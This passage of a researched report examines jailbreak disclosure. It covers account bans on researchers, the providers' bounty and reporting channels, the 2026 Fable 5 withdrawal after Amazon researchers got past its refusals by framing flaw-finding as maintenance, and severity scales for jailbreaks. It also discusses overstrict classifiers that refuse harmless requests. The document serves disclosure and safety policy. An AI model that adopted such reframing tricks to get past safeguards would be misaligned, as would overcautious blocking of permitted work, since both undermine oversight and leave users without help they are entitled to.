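The suspensions reported in July 2026 are harder to interpret. The Wall Street Journal reported that in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the Journal's findings, which draw on current and former employees of AI companies and outside specialists. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Scientists and defence experts later assessed how accurate and useful the answers were.

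Some of ChatGPT's answers about making biological weapons and poisons were detailed enough for a person with a high-school education to follow, according to a Korean newspaper report by 이 (2026), *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*. OpenAI suspended the users' accounts but did not notify the authorities.

None of these users has been publicly identified as a safety researcher, and Pearl reads the Journal as strongly implying that they were asking for their own purposes and not as part of a test. Some may have been students, crime writers or toxicologists, and others may have meant harm. OpenAI decided not to contact the police, which could mean that it saw no real threat or that it was slow to act on one. The episode shows that OpenAI suspends people over such questions, but not that it suspended anyone doing good-faith research.

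Being a researcher does not prove good faith either. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had cut off some researchers because they might be using Claude for bioweapon research, as Tom's Guide reported in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

### Whose cases become public

People with an audience are more likely to be heard, and the public record therefore gives a misleading impression of how bans usually end.

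| Who | How others heard about it | What the provider did | Was access restored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Southen | His posts, and articles with Gary Marcus | Midjourney banned four accounts | No sign that it was |
| Researchers known to Longpre and colleagues | An anonymous mention in a paper | Four companies suspended accounts | Unknown |
| Marco Figueroa | His post, which the press picked up | OpenAI sent a warning | He reported no loss of access |
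| Pliny the Liberator | His reputation as a jailbreaker | OpenAI banned him | Yes, quickly |
| log4j | His posts, then international coverage | OpenAI banned him | Yes, after 11 days |
| Chinese-speaking Codex user | A post on 12 October | OpenAI banned a four-year-old account | Unknown |

The two people known to have regained their accounts, Pliny and log4j, both had a public following. Gogineni's reassurance about reverse engineering was a reply to Eric S. Raymond, a well-known figure in open-source software who had attacked the AI companies' safety policies on X. The Chinese-speaking user had reported the same problem two weeks earlier, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI replied.

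Publicity didn't help Southen, and it may have made his position worse, because his posts embarrassed Midjourney. These cases also don't prove that OpenAI treats famous people better. Well-known researchers may have stronger cases or explain them better, and ordinary users who win appeals have little reason to announce it.

Even so, a small amount of selection in which cases become public can badly distort how often researchers appear to get their accounts back. Suppose a provider bans 200 good-faith researchers, ten of them well known. It restores the accounts of nine of the well-known researchers and 19 of the other 190. A journalist who hears only about the ten well-known researchers would conclude that 90% of researchers get their accounts back, when the true figure is 14%.

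The record is also biased against providers. A banned user can publish a sympathetic version of events and leave out the worst prompts, while the company may be unable to discuss a customer's conversations. Claims of innocence on social media therefore deserve some caution, especially when the provider hasn't confirmed a mistake. OpenAI apparently confirmed one in log4j's case. For the anonymous suspensions of 2024, neither the researchers' prompts nor the companies' reasons are public.

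## Where can a jailbreak be reported, and on what terms?

OpenAI and Anthropic may pay for reports of ordinary security flaws in ChatGPT and Claude, but their main bug bounties exclude jailbreaks. They accept some jailbreaks through separate channels, which cover few topics or require more secrecy. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks and offer less of an alternative.

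These channels are fairly new. In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was then starting to test one with HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies. The program was for universal jailbreaks and was open only to people Anthropic invited.

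### How many AI companies accept jailbreak reports?

Piao and colleagues measured how common such channels are. They took 264 companies from product lists compiled by the market research firm Gartner, and looked for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, on its own website and through search engines. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 companies (36%). Of the other 168, 48 (18% of the full sample) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Only 11 companies addressed jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them.

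The study's headline figure for jailbreaks, 27%, represents three companies out of 11, and one more would have raised it to 36%. Only about 1% of all 264 companies explicitly accepted jailbreaks, but most of the others had no rule on them either way. Companies also use different labels. Policies mentioned harmful or insecure output 22 times and accepted reports about it in ten of those cases, and some of those reports would probably involve a jailbreak.

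Vendors were much more willing to accept reports of flaws that endanger someone other than the person exploiting them. One such flaw is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in, for example, a web page, and another person's AI assistant follows them. Ten of the 14 vendors that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, and all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of that. A typical jailbreak has no such victim, so it fits poorly into these programmes.

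The classification looks reliable. Two of the researchers separately coded 100 passages, and their agreement was 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. The sample's average makes the leading AI developers look worse than they are, because it includes many firms that sell data-analysis platforms. Of those firms, 68% had no channel, compared with only 8% of companies that provide models. The data also ends in August 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic opened some of their current channels.

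### The channels compared

The table shows the main options for reporting a jailbreak. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract to keep information secret. The entries for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI come from the article *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 3 August 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.

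| Channel | Jailbreaks covered | Who can report | Payment | Secrecy and publication | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: email address | Any | Anyone | None offered | No separate terms | No separate promise |
| Anthropic: Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal, biological | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA; publication only with consent | None |
| Anthropic: public form | Universal, biological | Anyone | None offered | No terms given | None |
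| Anthropic: cyber programme | Cyber, in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No NDA; publication once timing is agreed | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty | Excluded, with possible exceptions | Public programme | Up to $7,500 | Confidential until OpenAI agrees (2024 rules) | "Prompt" first reply (2024 rules) |
| OpenAI: Bio Bounty | Universal, biological | Accepted applicants | $50,000, less for partial success | NDA | None |
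| Google: tools inside its products | Individual answers only | Any user | None | No terms given | None |
| Meta | Excluded | – | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI: email address | Any "model issue" | Anyone | None offered | No terms given | None |

Few of these channels have a promised response time, whereas Piao and colleagues found a response timeline in 65% of the policies that mentioned AI. Those timelines mostly apply to the flaws a company accepts, so they may not cover a jailbreak that is out of scope.

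### Anthropic

Anthropic's security bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. The version dated 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks and asks people to email them to a dedicated address, with enough detail to reproduce them. For security flaws, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and offers a legal safe harbor. It also supports researchers' right to publish, but only after it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for giving it. Researchers are free to report similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether any of these terms apply to an emailed jailbreak.

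Anthropic pays for jailbreaks only through its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which accepts applications all year. Participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and look for a single technique that gets detailed answers to them. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and decides at its sole discretion whether the answers reveal enough.

Participants must sign an NDA. They can tell people that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. They also can't reveal the questions, the other participants' identities or details of the models and classifiers they tested. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit and keep it indefinitely.

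Anthropic gives participants free access to a version of its most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect the public version, and they must use it only for authorised red teaming. They create their accounts with an email address issued by HackerOne, so Anthropic can recognise them as testers. This should prevent mistaken bans, but only for the people Anthropic accepts.

Everyone else can use the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. The form covers universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. On that page, Anthropic doesn't ask for an NDA, offer payment or say when it will reply. For conventional security flaws, Anthropic refers people to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025).

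Researchers get better terms for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking. In July 2026, after restoring public access to Fable 5, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks of that model through HackerOne. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can take part without signing an NDA, and that researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Researchers may also report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

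Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the biological and cyber programmes to outside pressure, not to the severity of the risk. After the withdrawal of Fable 5, Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle cyber jailbreaks. The timing fits, but Anthropic may also have a safety reason for treating biology differently. If a jailbroken model finds a software flaw, the software's maker can usually release a patch, whereas nobody can patch a pathogen. This is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret, but a weaker one to stop a researcher from saying in general terms that a jailbreak existed and Anthropic has fixed it.

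### OpenAI

OpenAI has excluded jailbreaks from its security bounty since at least 2024. In that year's rules, OpenAI said model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to submit them through a separate feedback form and offered no reward. On its general disclosure page, OpenAI describes the bug bounty and a way to send encrypted reports of security incidents, but no way to report jailbreaks.

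On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that don't count as security flaws. Like the first, it excludes jailbreaks, but it covers prompt injections that work at least half the time, harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to get around account restrictions. A researcher could therefore earn a reward for reporting a way around an account ban, but probably not for reporting a jailbreak.

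The programme also covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, so some of the probing of o1 that drew warnings from OpenAI in 2024 might now qualify for payment.

OpenAI may make exceptions case by case for other flaws that create "direct paths to user harm" if the researcher can identify "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine won't qualify. A jailbreak that produces real help with a weapon is much more serious, but the researcher would still have to propose a discrete fix, and OpenAI said in 2024 that such problems don't have one.

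The programme's highest reward is $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with a clear recommended remedy, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The programme uses the security bounty's rules, with some additions. The 2024 version of those rules required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

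OpenAI pays more for biological jailbreaks and handles them privately. At first it ran short campaigns. The *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) accepted applications for three weeks and asked for a 150-word plan. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened to applicants in April and offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got the model to answer five biological questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. Both programs placed "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA, so participants apparently couldn't even disclose that they had succeeded.

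On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 campaign into an ongoing programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. In an article published less than a month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked developers to replace programmes that last a month or two with year-round ones. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had largely done this for biology, although only for people they accept.

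Applicants to OpenAI's programme must already have a ChatGPT account and sign an NDA. The account requirement is presumably practical, but it could exclude a skilled jailbreaker whom OpenAI has banned.

OpenAI has announced two changes since August, but neither clearly gives outsiders a new way to report a jailbreak. On 1 September, before releasing a model with advanced hacking abilities, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would use a round-the-clock rapid-response programme to investigate new jailbreak findings, but it didn't say how outsiders could contact the programme. By early November, it had raised its top bug bounty payment to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). That is more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

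### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave). It relies instead on reporting tools built into its products. It also runs an Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program for reports of ways to misuse its products, but has rejected jailbreaks as a category.

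Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that repairs needn't take long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 partly supports both sides. Its new classifier quickly stopped one technique, but it also raised more false alarms, and the underlying weakness may take much longer to fix. Google's argument is a reasonable objection to paying for each jailbreak as a separate bug, but it doesn't justify having no inbox for detailed reports. OpenAI gave nearly the same reason in 2024 and still provided a form.

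Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. A user can also report an answer as illegal and explain which law it breaks, although Google warns that it may not act. Neither tool lets the user describe the technique that produced the answer, so Google could receive many reports of one universal jailbreak and treat them as unrelated.

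Meta also excludes jailbreaks and problems with model content, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who don't mention anywhere else to report them. Meta says it objects to some AI reports because nobody can reproduce them consistently, so it might consider a technique with a measured success rate, but researchers have no assurance that it would.

Microsoft's position is less clear. Piao and colleagues include it among nine "active supporters", companies that welcome AI reports and explain how they handle them. Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI flaws, and it had changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to adjust rewards. But Google and Meta are also in this group, so a researcher can't tell from the label whether Microsoft would accept a jailbreak.

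SpaceXAI excludes what it calls model issues from its bounty and asks people to email them to its safety team. Email should be more useful than Google's thumbs-down, because a researcher can explain the technique and attach evidence.

### What happened to the reports

Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that email address in October 2025, when the company was still called xAI. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. By the time the article appeared ten months later, he had received only an automated reply.

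This was a single report, and xAI may have acted on it without telling Barton-Cooper, who is also campaigning for a better system. Still, his account is first-hand and specific. Even if xAI did fix the flaw, a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the jailbreak still works, and so can't judge when it would be safe to publish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that being well connected helps only up to a point. FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release, and Gleave knows people at several others. He finds that the companies listen to his organisation but dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. The two have also had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for a finding, and a student who discovered the same jailbreak would probably have no such contacts.

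Fear of lawsuits is one suggested reason that some companies may ignore reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. In April 2026, OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. This shows that the company cares about such lawsuits, but not that it or anyone else has ignored a report because of them. Ignoring a report would also be a poor legal strategy, because the researcher keeps a copy. It is just as plausible that the safety team is too overworked to reply.

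### Do outsiders have a safe way to report?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that researchers who aren't accepted into a bounty programme, or who refuse its NDA, have no safe way to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons directly to the developer. Taken literally, this is too strong, because Anthropic's public form accepts universal biological jailbreaks from anyone, and its security policy gives an email address for jailbreaks of every kind. The article doesn't discuss either channel.

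Whether these routes are safe depends on how the person found the jailbreak. A May 2025 update to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the form as a way to report universal jailbreaks found on public platforms or forums. Someone who passes on a link has no violation to disclose, but someone who developed the jailbreak on their own account has broken the usage policy by testing without authorisation, and reporting it would reveal this to Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't promise on the form's page not to act against that person's account.

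The risk may be small, since there is no documented case of such a ban, but Anthropic gives researchers no assurance against it. Outsiders can reach the company, contrary to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim, but the two are right that it hasn't made reporting safe for people who did the testing themselves. Their claim is more accurate for OpenAI, which offers outsiders only a possible exception to its rules.

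Both companies limit their biological bounties to biological risks, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article describes them as also covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chemical-weapon jailbreak that Barton-Cooper sent to xAI would not have fitted either programme.

Other organisations offer partial alternatives. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its public contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A contest is better suited to someone who wants to start testing than to someone who already has a dangerous jailbreak to report. Researchers can also report jailbreaks through the CERT Coordination Center, and FLARE-AI, a tool released in July 2026, is meant to make this easier.

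Suppose a chemist finds one technique that gets Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to explain how to make a nerve agent. The chemist can email Anthropic and SpaceXAI, though neither clearly promises to reply. The chemist can also ask OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty for an exception. At Google, the chemist can only flag the answers one at a time, without explaining what they have in common.

If the technique also worked for biological weapons, the chemist could apply for Anthropic's $35,000 reward or OpenAI's $50,000. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it's unclear whether someone who submits a jailbreak under either company's NDA may then report it to other companies. The chemist would be wise to warn every affected company before signing anything, or at least to get written permission to do so. The chemist could use Anthropic's public form without signing an NDA at that stage, but it offers no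 reward.

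## How do providers judge and fix a reported jailbreak?

A provider that takes a jailbreak report seriously has to reproduce the jailbreak, rate its severity, repair the safeguards, test the repair and warn anyone else who may be affected. Companies usually do this privately. Anthropic's handling of a report about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is an exception, because the US government thought the jailbreak was much more serious than Anthropic did, and the government's response forced the model offline.

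### Reproducing the jailbreak

Engineers begin by running the reported prompts themselves. Because a model's answers vary, a single run can't disprove the report or show that an attacker could rely on the technique. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends also testing variants of the attack and trying it on other companies' models. Testing variants matters because a fix that blocks only the reported wording is easy to get around. Testing other models helps show how urgent the fix is, since a jailbreak is less urgent if attackers could get the same results from another model.

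The engineers also need to know which model wrote the answer. Flagged requests to Fable 5 go to the weaker Opus 4.8, so an alarming answer in a screenshot may have come from Opus 4.8 after the safeguard worked as intended.

### Did Pliny jailbreak Fable 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with classifiers meant to stop users from accessing its most dangerous hacking abilities.

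Soon after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker OpenAI had briefly banned a year earlier, announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He said he had used several AI agents to develop his prompts, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken its safety systems. It said he had coaxed Fable 5 into continuing after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. Anthropic examined his examples and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get dangerous content.

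Part of the disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic's spokesperson reserved the term for techniques that defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. But Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and counts that training among Fable 5's defences, so getting past a refusal does defeat a safeguard. Three weeks later, the company itself used the word more loosely when it wrote that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor.

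Pliny may well have found a minor jailbreak, but his screenshots are poor evidence of a serious one. Anthropic's rebuttal is more detailed, though it relies on logs that outsiders can't inspect. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction meant to stop people from creating cyberattacks had lasted only days. That is fair if the question is whether anyone got past a safeguard, but it doesn't show that attackers gained anything.

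### The Amazon report

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 in the same week. The most detailed public description of their work comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic gave her the researchers' paper and asked for her opinion. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026).

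In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris describes how researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary maintenance. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the researchers' paper discussed no new flaws in real software (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

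*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, as coordinated disclosure requires. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, not just Anthropic's.

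At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

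The letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't designed the powers for publicly accessible AI systems.

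### How serious was it?

The government's case came mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. He wrote on X that a trusted partner had found a way through the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards, which supports his point about the stakes.

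But the technique may not have reached those dangerous abilities. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce Fable 5's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had unlocked only routine defensive work.

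Moussouris agreed and went further, arguing that the behaviour in the paper was "not a guardrail bypass" because defenders need an AI model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair. It was technically a bypass, since Fable 5 had refused the same work when the researchers asked for it directly, but her more important claim is that the work was harmless. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. The organiser, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Most of the signatories hadn't read the paper, however, and Moussouris believed at the time that she was the only outside expert who had.

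Anthropic's comparison also has a limitation. The Amazon researchers tested flaws that were already known or that they had planted, and strong and weak models would do equally well if those flaws were easy to find. The comparison proves that the published demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but the same technique might still unlock something worse on a harder target.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed an experiment to test whether jailbreaking Fable 5 with the Amazon technique gives an attacker a useful advantage. Testers would take real, unpatched software containing a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would attack the software using Fable 5 and the Amazon technique, while others tried with the weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better than the weaker models, the jailbreak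 would have given the attacker no useful advantage on that target.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was right that the Amazon paper didn't justify withdrawing the model, but the government may have known more. CNAS mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5, whereas Anthropic understood that officials had seen only one potential jailbreak. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

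A source familiar with the government's thinking made a different complaint to Axios, saying Anthropic had dismissed the report as isolated when it should have repaired the flaw or paused access. This is a reasonable criticism of how a company handles a credible tester's warning. But it's hard to see how Anthropic could have trained and tested a repair in 90 minutes, and the government's letter didn't explain its specific concern.

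### The repair

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement, and officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no AI company knows how to build. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint way to judge future jailbreaks.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained the new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

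Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did fix it, at least for this technique. The fix also made the model worse for defenders, as she predicted, though Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks.

The repair also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's own account of what its classifiers are for. In July it published a list that divides cybersecurity work into four categories:

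- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, which includes penetration testing, red teaming and writing exploits. Anthropic blocks this until it has better ways to identify trustworthy users.
- **Low-risk dual use**, which includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic allows much of this but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
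- **Benign uses**, such as repairing simple or already identified flaws, which the classifiers are not meant to block.

Based on Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique produced work from the bottom two categories. Anthropic still trained a classifier to block it, probably more because it needed to satisfy the government than because it was worried about the technique.

### Why repairs block legitimate work

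A classifier has to separate requests that look alike. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may send the same code with the same question. If Anthropic makes the classifier stricter, it will catch more attackers but also block more programmers.

The base-rate effect that leads to mistaken bans also applies to blocked requests. Suppose users send a million coding requests a day and 100 of them come from attackers. A classifier that blocks 90 of those 100 and 0.1% of the rest stops about 1,000 harmless requests. A stricter version blocks 99 of the 100, but also 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless requests. It stops nine more attacks but blocks about 9,000 more harmless requests. That may be worthwhile if the attacks could shut down a hospital, but not if the attackers could get the same help from another model.

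Fable 5's filters were already unusually strict at launch, which Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* illustrates with the question "What is protein?" Anthropic later retrained its biology classifier so that it would trigger on far fewer harmless questions, which suggests that some of the original false alarms were avoidable.

Better design can also reduce wrongful blocks. In one system that Anthropic describes, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first classifier can be oversensitive because an exchange it flags by mistake gets a second check instead of a refusal. Some wrongful blocks remain because the second classifier can still misclassify ambiguous requests.

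A provider can also retrain the model to refuse. This has a similar drawback, because a model trained to refuse one kind of request may become less likely to help with harmless ones that resemble it. Closer monitoring can harm a provider's relations with customers. Anthropic says this has happened because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

Restricting access, the least targeted fix, can mean admitting only users whose identity the provider has checked or, as in June, shutting out everyone. For nearly three weeks, the export controls blocked every request to Fable 5, whether legitimate or malicious. They also put at risk the access of UK AISI, which helps find weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards.

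### Retesting and warning others

A fix that stops the reported prompts may still fail against a new variation. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak of its newest defences after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. A month later, UK AISI published its automated technique, which can refine an attack using only a system's responses. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its Fable 5 documentation that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. A successful retest therefore gives a provider some confidence for a while, but the provider has to keep testing as attackers improve.

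The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did the retest for the Amazon technique. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when the government acted.

Anthropic has promised to notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It will also take part in a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which will probably handle jailbreak reports. It makes no promise to warn rival developers, even though it found in its own tests that their models could do what Amazon had reported.

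### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When the dispute began, AI companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0, for a jailbreak with no severity, up to CJS-4, for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic calculates the level by adding up scores on four axes.

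| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker who knows the technique still needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
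| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how easy or well known it is. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score, because an attacker who needs an expert to pick the one useful answer out of twenty has gained less.

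The total sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it but not lower it, so a company can't calculate a high score and then find reasons to assign a lower level. Reviewers might raise the level if a single answer is dangerous enough by itself, such as one revealing a new critical flaw in widely used software. They might also raise it if the weakness will take a long time to repair or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

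Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that caused worldwide alarm in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model just before the flaw became public and got it to point out the faulty code, the capability gain would have been large, assuming no other tool could find it. A technique that found only that flaw would score zero for breadth, but reviewers would continue grading and could raise the level because the flaw was new, critical and present in so much software.

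If providers compare a jailbreak with existing tools to judge its severity, and an easily jailbroken rival model counts as an existing tool, then one company's weak safeguards lower the severity of jailbreaks found in other companies' models. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that testers had broken the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

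Because of the discoverability axis, publishing a jailbreak raises its score, while keeping it secret during repairs helps keep the score down. This accurately reflects the immediate danger, but if the provider repairs high-scoring jailbreaks first, the most discreet researchers may wait longest for a fix.

On this scale, Anthropic would have scored the Amazon report's capability gain at or near zero, while Sacks, who thought it gave access to a cyberweapon, would have scored it near the top. The scale would not have settled their argument, but it would have shown them that they disagreed about capability gain, which an experiment like thezvi's can measure.

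Anthropic's draft also covers only hacking, so it doesn't apply to a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon, like the one Barton-Cooper reported to xAI.

### Have other companies adopted it?

The idea has spread beyond Anthropic and its partners, although the draft is not yet an industry standard. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had proposed its own rating system. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate conventional software flaws. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four axes.

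A shared scale will be useful only if different companies give the same jailbreak roughly the same rating and governments accept that rating. The Forum's proposal does not yet meet either condition.

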